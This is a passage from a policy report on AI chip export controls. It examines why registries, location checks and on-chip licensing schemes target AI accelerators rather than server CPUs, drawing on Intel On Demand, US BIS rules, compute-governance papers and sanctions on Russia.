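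This largely answers Schneier's objection. An operating system can block the report or not request one, but it cannot forge the signature. The secret is inside the processor, not on the motherboard, so it stays with the CPU when someone resells it. The attestation functions in recent server CPUs would be a natural starting point for proving which chip responded to a location check.

The attestation report does not contain a location, so a Xeon would produce an equally valid report in Singapore or Shenzhen. It also describes only the protected program, so the customer learns nothing about other work on the same machine. If Intel or AMD withdrew a stolen chip's certificate, cautious cloud customers would stop trusting the chip, but a smuggler running his own programs would not need their trust. He would also have physical access to the server, and researchers have extracted attestation keys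 from some Intel and AMD processors.

### Paid activation

None of these functions changes what a CPU can do. Intel has tried twice to sell processors with some features switched off, which buyers could pay to switch on later. This is the closest CPUs have come to on-chip licensing.

The first attempt, the Intel Upgrade Service of 2010, was for the Pentium G6951, a $99 desktop processor. For another $50, the buyer could unlock Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at once, and one more megabyte of the fast memory called cache. According to eWeek, the user ran a small installer, typed in a key and restarted the PC. TechPowerUp adds that Intel's activation server checked the key. Intel said the service, which did not last long, gave people an easy way to upgrade without hiring a professional.

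Intel tried again with server chips, unveiling Software Defined Silicon in 2021, according to TechSpot, and later renaming it Intel On Demand. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022) describes how it works in Linux. The owner writes a certificate, containing a key, to permanent memory inside the CPU. The owner then loads a second file, the activation payload, which the CPU checks against that key before it turns on the new feature. The Linux kernel documentation shows the certificate as a file that an administrator can write but not read. Software can read a record of what is active. Because the check happens inside the processor, typing a stolen key into a modified program would not be enough to turn on a feature.

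Customers could unlock a feature permanently with one payment or pay according to use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* lists the features as SGX and several units that speed up jobs such as moving data, balancing network traffic and analysing databases. The list does not include AMX, the matrix engine in the same processors. Server buyers complained that Intel wanted them to pay twice for units already in the chips they had bought.

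Intel appears to have ended On Demand. It archived its public software repository for the scheme in November 2025 and took most of the documentation off its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the scheme was available on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors but is absent from the newer Xeon 6. These articles draw largely on a report by the Linux news site Phoronix. They infer the ending from what Intel removed and cite no announcement from the company.

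On Demand shows that a CPU maker can make part of a chip depend on a signed file after the chip has been sold. It falls well short of the on-chip licensing that researchers propose for AI accelerators, because an unlicensed Xeon still worked as a normal server processor and a permanent licence did not depend on the chip's location. It also provides little evidence about whether on-chip licensing would withstand a determined attacker, because breaking On Demand would have unlocked only a few specialised features, whereas breaking the lock on a smuggled AI chip could make the whole chip usable.

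### How far missing technology explains the omission

Technical limits explain very little of why a registry would leave out CPUs. Server processors from Intel and AMD have permanent numbers that an inspector can read, which is all a registry of AI accelerators would need. Location checks would take more work, because none of these CPU functions measures distance and someone would have to write and test firmware that gave a signed answer quickly and predictably. But the proposals ask accelerator makers to do similar work, and recent server CPUs already have protected signing keys.

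The technical gap is widest for on-chip licensing. Intel designed On Demand to add optional features, so licensing the whole processor, or even just its matrix engine, would need a new design. Intel has also left On Demand out of its newer chips. But accelerator makers would have to develop this kind of licensing too.

Cheaper and older CPUs are a more serious obstacle. Most of these functions are in server chips, and manufacturers turn off the identification number in the desktop models that have it. A firmware update might add a location check to a recent Xeon, but it cannot add a signing key to an old processor made without one. A rule that covered only new server CPUs would mostly avoid this problem, since Intel and AMD could build on functions they already include. The Pentium III affair and the complaints about On Demand suggest that the first resistance would come from customers, and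 would probably be stronger abroad, where buyers might suspect that an American tracking function was being used to spy on them.

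## 2022 to 2024: Why controls and tracking proposals settled on AI accelerators

When the United States introduced new controls on fast chips in October 2022, server CPUs already had permanent identification numbers and signing keys, and officials had been rating processors by speed for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still wrote its main new category around AI accelerators. Researchers who proposed chip registries and on-chip licences over the next two years mostly focused on accelerators too. They gave several reasons for leaving out ordinary chips but said little about server CPUs in particular.

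### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The new controls began in late August 2022, when the US government sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting some of their exports, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave its aim as restricting China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, intelligence work and surveillance. Officials said China was using these systems to speed up military decisions, monitor citizens, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. AI was therefore only part of the concern. Officials had also worried about weapons simulation in the 1990s, and it can run on computers built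 from ordinary processors.

The rule created two categories of fast chip, 3A090 and 3A991.p. Companies needed a licence to send 3A090 chips to China, and BIS would presume against granting most applications. The new restriction on 3A991.p chips, which BIS called "lower-level", was an anti-terrorism control that applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea. A chip qualified for 3A991.p at 8 trillion 8-bit operations per second and for 3A090 at 600 trillion, 75 times as many. In this first version, 3A090 also required a chip to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

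BIS named CPUs only in the lighter category. Its two lists of example chips share nine types, and the only other difference is that the 3A090 list adds application-specific chips, which are designed for a single kind of job. BIS wrote both lists for the same document, so it probably left CPUs out of 3A090 on purpose.

The wording of 3A090 supports CSET's view that the category would cover a fast enough CPU. BIS wrote that the category "includes" the listed types, which leaves room for others. One of its speed tests applied to "digital processor units executing machine instructions", which describes a CPU quite well. The operations that counted toward the score included the parts of a matrix operation, so the work of a CPU's matrix engine would count too. The rule's introduction does not discuss whether CPUs are covered.

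Some export controls still applied to CPUs. An older paragraph of 3A991 already covered microprocessors with a clock speed above 25 MHz, and the 733 MHz Pentium III had run at almost thirty times that speed. The 2022 rule also restricted certain items bound for a Chinese supercomputer, regardless of the speed of each chip. And BIS still applied adjusted peak performance (APP), the measure it had adopted in 2006, to complete computers. One company that commented on the 2022 rule gave the current APP limit as 29 weighted teraflops, up from 0.75 in 2006 and soon to rise to 70. BIS replied that the two measures differ because 3A090 concerns the speed of a single chip and APP adds up the speed of many. A Chinese buyer could therefore obtain a fast server CPU fairly freely, but might still need a licence for a very fast computer built from many of them.

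A year later BIS revised the rule after receiving 43 sets of comments. It defended a narrow approach, saying that it wanted to restrict trade where national security required it without impairing civilian trade (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It had meant the controls to apply to "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but Chinese factories did not make. Both points favour a short list of chips. When a commenter pointed out that the definition of an operation might be broad enough to catch routers and switches, BIS answered that it had never intended to control telecommunications equipment.

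The 2023 revision also introduced a test for chips below the main threshold, based on whether they were "designed or marketed" for data centres. The test addresses a problem particular to GPUs, which companies sell both to gamers and to people who train models. Server CPUs are plainly meant for data centres, so the test does not explain why they are left out.

### Four properties of computing power

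In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, made a more general argument that governments can regulate AI through compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It argues that compute is suitable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate its supply. The paper rates compute high on all four properties and gives no high ratings to the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. This comparison explains why a government might track chips instead of algorithms, but it is less useful for deciding which chips to track, because CPUs are also physical objects that a government can find and count.

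Detectability depends on the size of the installation. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators in one place, with a great deal of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues calculate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s (2,500 machines, each with eight chips and drawing 10.2 kilowatts) would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. A building of CPU servers drawing the same power would be just as visible from the air, and its owner would need similar permits. But finding it would reveal much less than finding an accelerator cluster, which would at least give an inspector a reason to ask about AI work. Most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so satellite images may not show whether anyone inside is working on AI.

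Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. This is true of CPUs too. An export control, however, has to keep a buyer from getting any chip that would do the job, which is much harder when thousands of dealers sell such chips and millions of people already own one. Two of the Stanford criteria from 1998, the number installed and the vendor's distribution channels, therefore count against controlling CPUs.

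CPUs are about as quantifiable as accelerators. Governments have been scoring CPUs since the days of MTOPS, and a matrix engine's peak speed can be calculated from the chip's specifications, as a GPU's can. But CPU counts are harder to interpret. Companies mostly buy data-centre accelerators for AI, so a count of a country's accelerators is a rough guide to its capacity for AI work. A count of its server CPUs would mostly reflect web hosting, databases and office software. To estimate AI capacity from that count, an official would need to know which CPUs had matrix engines and whether anyone was using those engines.

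AI accelerators and general-purpose processors differ most in who supplies them. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite, so a regulator could reach most of the supply through one company. Intel and AMD design the CPUs in most servers, but they have more competitors, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei, which have all used Arm's technology to design their own server CPUs. RISC-V, a newer alternative, is an open standard for the instructions a processor runs. Anyone can design a chip to it without paying for a licence, so there is no owner a government could ask to turn a customer away.

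Manufacturing is much more concentrated than design, for CPUs as well as accelerators. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, the most advanced processes at the time, and Samsung had the rest. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest features. A firm that designs a competitive Arm or RISC-V server CPU still needs TSMC, Samsung or Intel to make it. A registry that enrolled chips at the factory would therefore involve more designers if it included server CPUs, but almost the same manufacturers. Chinese production could weaken such a registry for both kinds of chip, since a Chinese factory had already made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei phones by 2023.

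Server CPUs therefore have most of the four properties, though often in a weaker form. The argument for leaving them out has to rest on the burden of including them, or on how little a government would learn by doing so.

### Where Sastry and colleagues draw the line

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" lists safeguards against misuse of the powers it proposes, and the first is to "Exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute from governance". Almost everyone now depends on computers in daily life, the paper argues, and governments that monitored all of them could invade people's privacy, expose trade secrets and gain a dangerous amount of control over the economy. Applying the rules only to the chips and data centres that developers need for the largest models would reduce most of these dangers. Training a model at the threshold in President Biden's 2023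 executive order on AI would take at least $100 million of rented computing, far more than any ordinary user or university laboratory would spend.

They also argue on practical grounds that AI chips are few, distinct, expensive and hard to make, while the supply chain for computer chips in general is far less concentrated. They estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1 percent of all chips made at 7 nanometres or below in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules covering only these chips would leave nearly all computing unaffected.

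This argument is strong against tracking every processor but weaker against tracking server CPUs, because the one-in-400,000 figure compares AI chips with everything the industry makes, including the simple controllers in household appliances. A rule for server CPUs with matrix engines would cover far more chips than a rule for accelerators, but it would not cover phones, laptops or home computers, which raise most of the privacy concerns. The paper's distinction between AI and non-AI chips does not settle how to classify a server CPU with a matrix engine, since it can do both kinds of work.

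Sastry and colleagues expect the boundary to move, and recommend that regulators review their lists and thresholds at least once a year. They warn that consumer and AI hardware may become harder to tell apart, and that someone could in principle train a model on many linked gaming GPUs, with some loss of performance. But they do not think the set of covered chips must grow as other chips improve. They call compute "ungovernable" when controls on it would not work or would do too much collateral damage, and suggest using the more powerful, governed chips to build defences against harmful uses of the rest. Their main examples are defences against cyber attacks and new pathogens. On this view, a government could know that CPUs were a gap and reasonably leave it open.

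### What the other proposals cover

In the October 2023 revision, BIS invited comments on technical ways, such as on-chip controls, to stop 3A090 and 4A090 items from working together in large numbers to train powerful models. Those codes cover accelerators and the computers that contain them, so the responses were necessarily about that hardware. A 2024 working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, has both codes in its title.

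Shavit's 2023 proposal for checking compliance with rules on AI training, which Sastry and colleagues drew on for their registry idea, was also limited by type of chip. It aimed to assure governments that nobody was using large numbers of specialised machine-learning chips for a forbidden training run, while leaving consumer devices alone. The CNAS working paper that describes the Malaysian smuggling scheme is about AI chips too.

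*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor that checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules. The mechanism would go on "powerful AI accelerators used in datacenters, not on anyone's personal devices". The paper focuses on accelerators because their supply chain is very concentrated and developers need huge numbers of them to train leading models.

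A server CPU is neither an AI accelerator nor a personal device, so the sentence leaves it out without giving a reason that applies to it. The distinction is meant to reassure readers about government surveillance, but that concern applies much more to a laptop than to a rack of Xeons in a cloud company's data centre. The proposal would already install the mechanism in data centres of that kind.

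The proposal does use general-purpose processors to enforce rules on accelerators, but it places no rules on those processors themselves. In the preferred version, the secure processor is a simple general-purpose processor. An alternative is to put the checks in the CPU that controls a server's accelerators and enclose the whole server.

### Reasons that readers have to infer

These authors give three reasons: the supply of accelerators is concentrated, accelerators are used to train the largest models, and wider controls could harm privacy and trade. Several other explanations are plausible, but they are inferences.

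Speed, one of CSET's two explanations for the omission of CPUs, is the most obvious. If BIS left CPUs out because it thought them too slow to reach the 3A090 thresholds, it was making a forecast about products, and the omission should have ended when CPUs crossed those thresholds. The notices to Nvidia and AMD also support this explanation, since they suggest that officials started from particular GPUs already on the market and wrote a category to fit them.

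Cost may have influenced the engineers. Petrie and colleagues require that their mechanism add little to the price of a GPU, and they were building a prototype for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. A secure case with its own processor, sensors and battery is easier to justify on a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars than on a cheaper CPU. They do not make this comparison, and the cost argument would not apply to a registry.

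The scope may also have carried over from one proposal to the next. BIS defined 3A090, then asked researchers how to control the chips in it, and legislators later used the same codes to decide which products a tracking bill should cover. Researchers answering BIS had no particular reason to ask whether the category was complete. This would explain why even authors who discuss gaming GPUs at some length write so little about server CPUs.

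Controls and tracking proposals may also have left out CPUs because they emphasize training. CPUs that do AI work mostly run finished models, and Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on computing power cannot reliably reach people who run a few copies of a model on modest hardware. They concentrate on development because they think regulators can find the most dangerous systems at that stage. But running models takes up most of the computing power devoted to AI. They cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that it made up 90 percent of the division's own AI workload. A government that cares mainly about who trains the next leading model can ignore CPUs more safely than one that wants to limit how much AI another country can use.

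A rule can also set the boundary by total computing speed instead of chip type. The 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any computing cluster above a certain total speed if it was in one data centre and had fast enough connections between its machines. Sastry and colleagues give the threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, regardless of chip type. Reaching it would take about 100,000 H100s at the speed they quote for 16-bit arithmetic (10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴)). A rule like this covers CPUs in principle but would almost never apply to them in practice, so it avoids both the burden of tracking ordinary servers and the need to decide whether a new chip counts as an accelerator. It relies on owners to report their clusters, so it would do little about smugglers.

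Leaving some chips out limits how strict the rules for the others can usefully be. Petrie and colleagues discuss a cap on the size of cluster that people could build, without further checks, from the modified accelerators they propose. They note that there would be little point in setting the cap below what someone could already build from chips without the mechanism. For example, if a buyer could assemble a cluster of 10¹⁸ operations per second from untracked hardware, holding owners of tracked accelerators to 10¹⁷ would burden them without stopping anyone else from building a larger cluster.

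## 2023 to 2024: How location checks, registries and on-chip licences work, and what a CPU would need

Tracking CPUs would help only if the mechanisms designed for accelerators also worked on them. In 2023 and 2024 researchers published fairly detailed designs for location checks, registries and on-chip licences. Engineers have since tested location checks on Nvidia GPUs. The designs barely cover CPUs, so most of what follows about CPUs is inferred from how the mechanisms work.

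### Location checks

A landmark server has to know which chip it is talking to before the chip's distance means anything. The manufacturer therefore stores a secret key inside each chip, where the owner cannot read it, and keeps a matching public key that verifies the chip's signatures. The check then has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
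3. The landmark verifies the signature, which shows that the reply is new and came from that chip.
4. The landmark measures how long the exchange took and converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia or part of Indonesia, but not in China. The real distance is nearly always shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a regulator can narrow the area by drawing circles around several landmarks and finding where they overlap.

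*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), works through two cases using real network timings to a landmark in Osaka. The timings are one-way, so the paper multiplies them by 200 km per millisecond without halving. A signal from a Tokyo data centre takes 4.665 milliseconds, which gives a maximum distance of 933 km and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives 4,848 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes most of China but also all of Japan, so the result gives an investigator a reason to ask where a chip is but does not prove that it has left Japan.

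A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic often takes roundabout routes. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A regulator worried about unusually fast connections could assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The 10-millisecond reply would then give a limit of 1,500 km. But IAPS found in experiments with real timings that chips close to a landmark would often fail this stricter test, perhaps more than half the time.

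The task is easier if the government only wants to know whether a chip is outside the restricted countries. A few landmarks could cover all of South America, which is far from China and Russia, while a large city in East Asia might need its own. IAPS thought several dozen would probably be enough worldwide, although Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500.

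Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method would also miss a diversion from a ship or warehouse until someone installed the chip and connected it to a network, because the chip cannot answer before then. They and IAPS accept that a skilled owner could falsify the timing, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the scheme works only if owners cannot read the keys. IAPS compares an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses more sophisticated senders.

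### Tests up to 2026

Tests so far suggest that the basic method works when the owner cooperates. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, in which the landmark ran on Google Cloud Run, a service for running programs in Google's data centres. This suggests that a government could rent much of its landmark network. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary.

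Nvidia has been working on its own location check. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report, describes software that infers a GPU's country or region from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software would be available first for Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed developing the technology, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that Nvidia had only demonstrated it privately and had not formally confirmed that it could locate a chip.

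In its announcement, Nvidia describes an optional program that customers install to monitor the condition of their GPUs. Nvidia does not mention estimating location from delays, and it denies that its GPUs contain tracking hardware or kill switches. The program could help an honest operator show that its chips are in place, but an operator with something to hide could choose not to install it. The later requirement for some foreign cloud companies to adopt Nvidia's software would partly address this problem.

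*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a June 2026 test in which 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices, placed a server with Nvidia B200 chips within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 decoy sites. The researchers needed no key from Nvidia and no special access to the machine. But this was a single run on a cloud server, and presumably nobody was trying to mislead the probes.

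Testing against a determined opponent is less advanced. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned site where a government-funded institute would try to defeat the company's system. The institute would write the test plan without showing it to the company and would publish negative results too. One target is to detect unauthorised movement of GPUs.

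### Location checks on a CPU

Server CPUs are the easiest case because recent ones already have a protected signing key. Intel runs a service that can check signed evidence from an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU in one request.

The main technical problem is probably speed. A cloud customer who asks a CPU to prove its identity can wait for the answer, but in a location check every millisecond spent on the signature adds 100 km to the radius of the circle the chip could be in. If a CPU took 10 milliseconds to sign, a chip in Tokyo could no longer prove to the Osaka landmark that it was outside China. Engineers could time a short exchange first and have the CPU sign a record of it afterwards. The CPU maker would have to build that exchange into protected firmware, so that other software could not answer in the chip's place.

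That firmware would also reach owners through more companies than GPU firmware does. Nvidia writes the firmware for its GPUs and can issue one update for each model. A server's startup firmware usually comes from the maker of the motherboard or the whole machine, which combines its own code with code from Intel or AMD and often from a specialist BIOS company. Intel could write a location check once, but each manufacturer would have to test it on its own boards and distribute it, and some would no longer support their older models.

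Location checks are harder for laptops because people carry them around. An accelerator normally stays in one rack, so a sudden change in its reply times is a reason to investigate, as IAPS suggests. A laptop that replies from Kuala Lumpur on Monday and Shanghai on Thursday probably belongs to someone on a business trip. Hotel and home internet connections also add delays, so many laptops would fail the check in countries where they were allowed to be. Tracking a laptop would also track its owner, which would revive the privacy dispute over the Pentium III in a more serious form.

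Many CPUs are in machines that never connect to the internet. Computers that control factory machinery or hold classified files, for example, are often offline on purpose, so an official could conclude very little if a CPU didn't answer a location check. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same problem for accelerators, since some AI developers want to isolate their clusters for security. But there are relatively few large clusters, and inspectors could visit them.

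Embedded processors, in products such as routers, cars and medical scanners, would be the hardest to cover. Many have no suitable key, and their owners may never update them or know they are there. Petrie and colleagues propose a sealed accelerator case with a secure processor inside, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that this processor could also answer location checks. Development might take one to two years, and mass production and fitting to existing chips another year. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) instead explores recognising a GPU by the characteristics of its hardware. Methods like these might help with an older server, but they would be impractical for a processor soldered into a car. A location rule for CPUs would probably have to be limited to servers.

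### Registries and sampled inspections

A registry could begin at the factory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that a group of governments monitor the plants that can make advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. The governments would track each wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, through cutting and packaging. If a wafer or chip went missing, the last holder would be responsible. The registry would link each chip's permanent ID to its final owner and would need an update after any resale or damage.

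Inspectors would then check the reports by choosing chips at random. Suppose that a fraction q of the chips on an owner's list are missing. One random check fails to find a missing chip with probability 1 − q, and s checks all fail with probability (1 − q)ˢ. To have a probability p of finding at least one, the inspector needs

s ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, it takes 230 checks to have a 90 percent chance of finding a missing one. That number is roughly the same whether the owner has 10,000 chips or a million.

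Shavit uses the same reasoning to find chips that took part in a forbidden training run. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory once every ten days on average. The relevant fraction is the share of the owner's chips used in the run, multiplied by the chance that a chip saved at least one fingerprint in the inspection period. Over 30 days this chance is about 95 percent (1 − e⁻³). Training OpenAI's GPT-3 would take ten H100s for a year, which is 1 percent of a stock of 1,000. Inspectors would have to check 243 of the 1,000 chips a year, slightly more than in the simpler case because a chip used in the run might not have saved a fingerprint.

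The table gives Shavit's results for several run sizes, assuming a 90 percent chance of catching each run within 30 days of its end.

| Training run (total operations) | H100s needed to finish in a year | Checks a year among 1,000 H100s | Among 100,000 | Among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³) | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM, a Google model (2.56 × 10²⁴) | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
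| Projected larger model (9.9 × 10²⁴) | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected larger model (1.27 × 10²⁶) | 4,030 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of checks needed rises with the total number of chips, because the ones used in a training run become harder to find, and falls as the run gets larger. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 checks a year, assuming there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

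A CPU registry would need fewer checks than it first appears. Slower chips have to be used in larger numbers, so the number of checks depends on the total computing speed of the stock, not on how many chips it contains. If a server CPU had a twentieth of the speed of an H100, adding twenty CPUs to the registry would add only as many checks as adding one H100. A smuggler would likewise have to move more CPUs than H100s to get the same computing power.

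Inspectors would learn less from each check of a CPU, however. Shavit's fingerprints come from an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights during training. A CPU's ordinary memory also holds databases, web pages and customers' files. Even on accelerators, Shavit had found no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Inspectors might therefore only be able to confirm that a CPU was still there.

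Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could confirm this without a visit by selecting serial numbers at random from a registry and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs, and they cite a study in which a supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 GPUs a year. BIS could also lend a substitute while it examined the chip. A technician can usually remove a server CPU too, but only after shutting down the server and everything it is running. A laptop CPU is usually soldered to the board, so the owner would have to send the whole computer.

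Transfer reports would probably be the weakest part of a CPU registry. Avellar and Grunewald describe how accelerators already pass from a handful of major distributors to a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. CPUs are sold through all of these channels and through retail shops, and dealers resell used servers when companies replace them. Shavit would exempt the few individuals who buy data-centre accelerators, but the same exemption for CPUs would remove most consumer chips from the registry.

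A registry would also have trouble tracking chips built into other products. A CPU may go from Intel to a server manufacturer, then to a company that makes medical scanners, and then to a hospital. The hospital's invoice lists a scanner, and its purchasing department may not know which processor is inside. The registry would need a rule on who reports the transfer and whether the scanner's serial number can be recorded in place of the CPU's.

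A registry limited to data centres would avoid most of these problems. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS already requires certain approved data centres, which it calls validated end users, to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. An operator could add its server CPUs to the same log, using the chips' existing identification numbers.

### On-chip licences

The Center for a New American Security's 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposed offline licensing. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) turned the idea into a specific design that manufacturers might add through a firmware update. Petrie was also lead author on the proposal to seal accelerators in tamper-proof cases.

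In this design, a licence is a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its secret key. When the chip starts, it checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence has the right chip ID, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number so the licence cannot be reused, and counts down the allowance as it runs. At zero it stops and checks for another licence, and it will not compute without one.

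Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running continuously at 2 billion cycles per second would use in 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. The licence expires after a certain amount of use, not on a fixed date. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to turn chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, energy and data moved to and from memory.

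The chip does not need an internet connection. An owner could send a list of chip IDs to the regulator, even by email, and load the licences that came back. The regulator could stop issuing them if an inspection found that chips were missing. The design would somewhat inconvenience honest owners, because a chip loses its remaining allowance when its power goes off.

Petrie estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is less optimistic and thinks on-chip metering still needs research. Ansari notes the absence of working prototypes and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years for wide deployment. The two partly address different designs. Petrie describes a minimal firmware version and accepts that it would be open to physical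 attack, while many of the designs Ansari reviews would need new hardware. The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but Ansari notes that their designers built them for debugging and considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

The first problem with licensing a CPU is recovering after the licence expires. If a GPU stops, the CPU can still display the error, request a new licence and load it. But a CPU that stops takes down the operating system, the network connection and the program that would have fetched the licence. Many servers have a small management processor that might deliver a new one, but owners of home computers would usually have no easy equivalent. A late renewal could also shut down systems unrelated to AI, such as a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

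Petrie's design also suits chips that run continuously. If a computer loses its allowance whenever it is off, an owner who turns it on every morning needs 365 licences a year. Petrie notes that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for recording which licences it has used. At one bit per licence, 100 bits would run out after 100 days. Clock cycles are also a poor measure for a CPU, because a payroll program would use up the allowance at the same rate as a neural network.

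### Licensing only the matrix engine

A more sensible version would license only the CPU's matrix engine. O'Gara and colleagues note that a licensing mechanism can limit one capability and leave the others alone, though they do not apply this to CPUs. Without a licence, the computer would still start and run ordinary programs, but no program could use the engine. The chip would count matrix operations instead of clock cycles.

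Intel On Demand is a partial precedent for on-chip licences in CPUs. The extra circuitry might be small. Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, in which security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each are spread across a chip. Each block checks the licence and can switch off the logic it controls. If a CPU maker put one beside the matrix engine in each of 64 cores, the blocks would use fewer than 2.6 million transistors in total, a tiny share of those in a server CPU.

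The weakness of locking the engine is that software can do the same arithmetic without it, and AI programs commonly choose the fastest unit available on the chip. On 8-bit numbers, one of Intel's AMX units can perform up to 1,024 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, while a core with two 512-bit vector units can do 128 (two units, each handling 64 numbers). Locking the engine would cut the core's peak speed on this work to about an eighth, and someone could make up the difference by using about eight times as many CPUs.

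The loss would often be smaller in practice. A language model uses nearly all its weights to write each new word, and a CPU usually has to fetch them from ordinary memory. If that memory is already too slow to keep the matrix engine busy, switching to the vector units makes less difference. Training would lose more because it processes many words at once and reuses the weights after fetching them. The lock would therefore have the least effect on running finished models, the AI work that CPUs mostly do.

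A government could lock the vector units too, but programs for video, compression and scientific simulation use them constantly, so the chip would have to detect AI work and restrict only that. Ansari reports that software using signals such as power draw and memory traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cloud data centres. The cloud provider cooperated in those tests, and nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work. The software also relies on measurements that a cloud company collects from its own machines, and the owner of a smuggled server would have no reason to share them.

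## 2022 to 2026: What the effort to keep ordinary processors out of Russia shows

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several partners restricted exports of the electronics found in Russian weapons, including CPUs and much simpler parts. The governments tried to enforce these restrictions without on-chip controls, while researchers were designing location checks for AI accelerators. The restrictions are the closest recent test of tracking ordinary processors, although the governments were worried about missiles and drones, not AI.

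### Customs codes, company lists and letters

The partners agreed on a common high-priority list of the goods they most want to keep from Russia. Shippers declare goods to customs under numeric codes whose first six digits mean the same thing worldwide, and the list consists of 50 such codes in six tiers. Integrated circuits are in the top tier. One code, 854231, covers "processors and controllers", according to Risinger and Hilgenstock's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026), published by the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics. A shipper can therefore declare a server CPU under the same code as a simple washing machine controller.

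*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same institute, favours broad codes because customs officers can't inspect every cargo and telling advanced chips apart takes specialist knowledge. A rule that covered only CPUs with matrix engines would be hard to enforce at the border for the same reasons.

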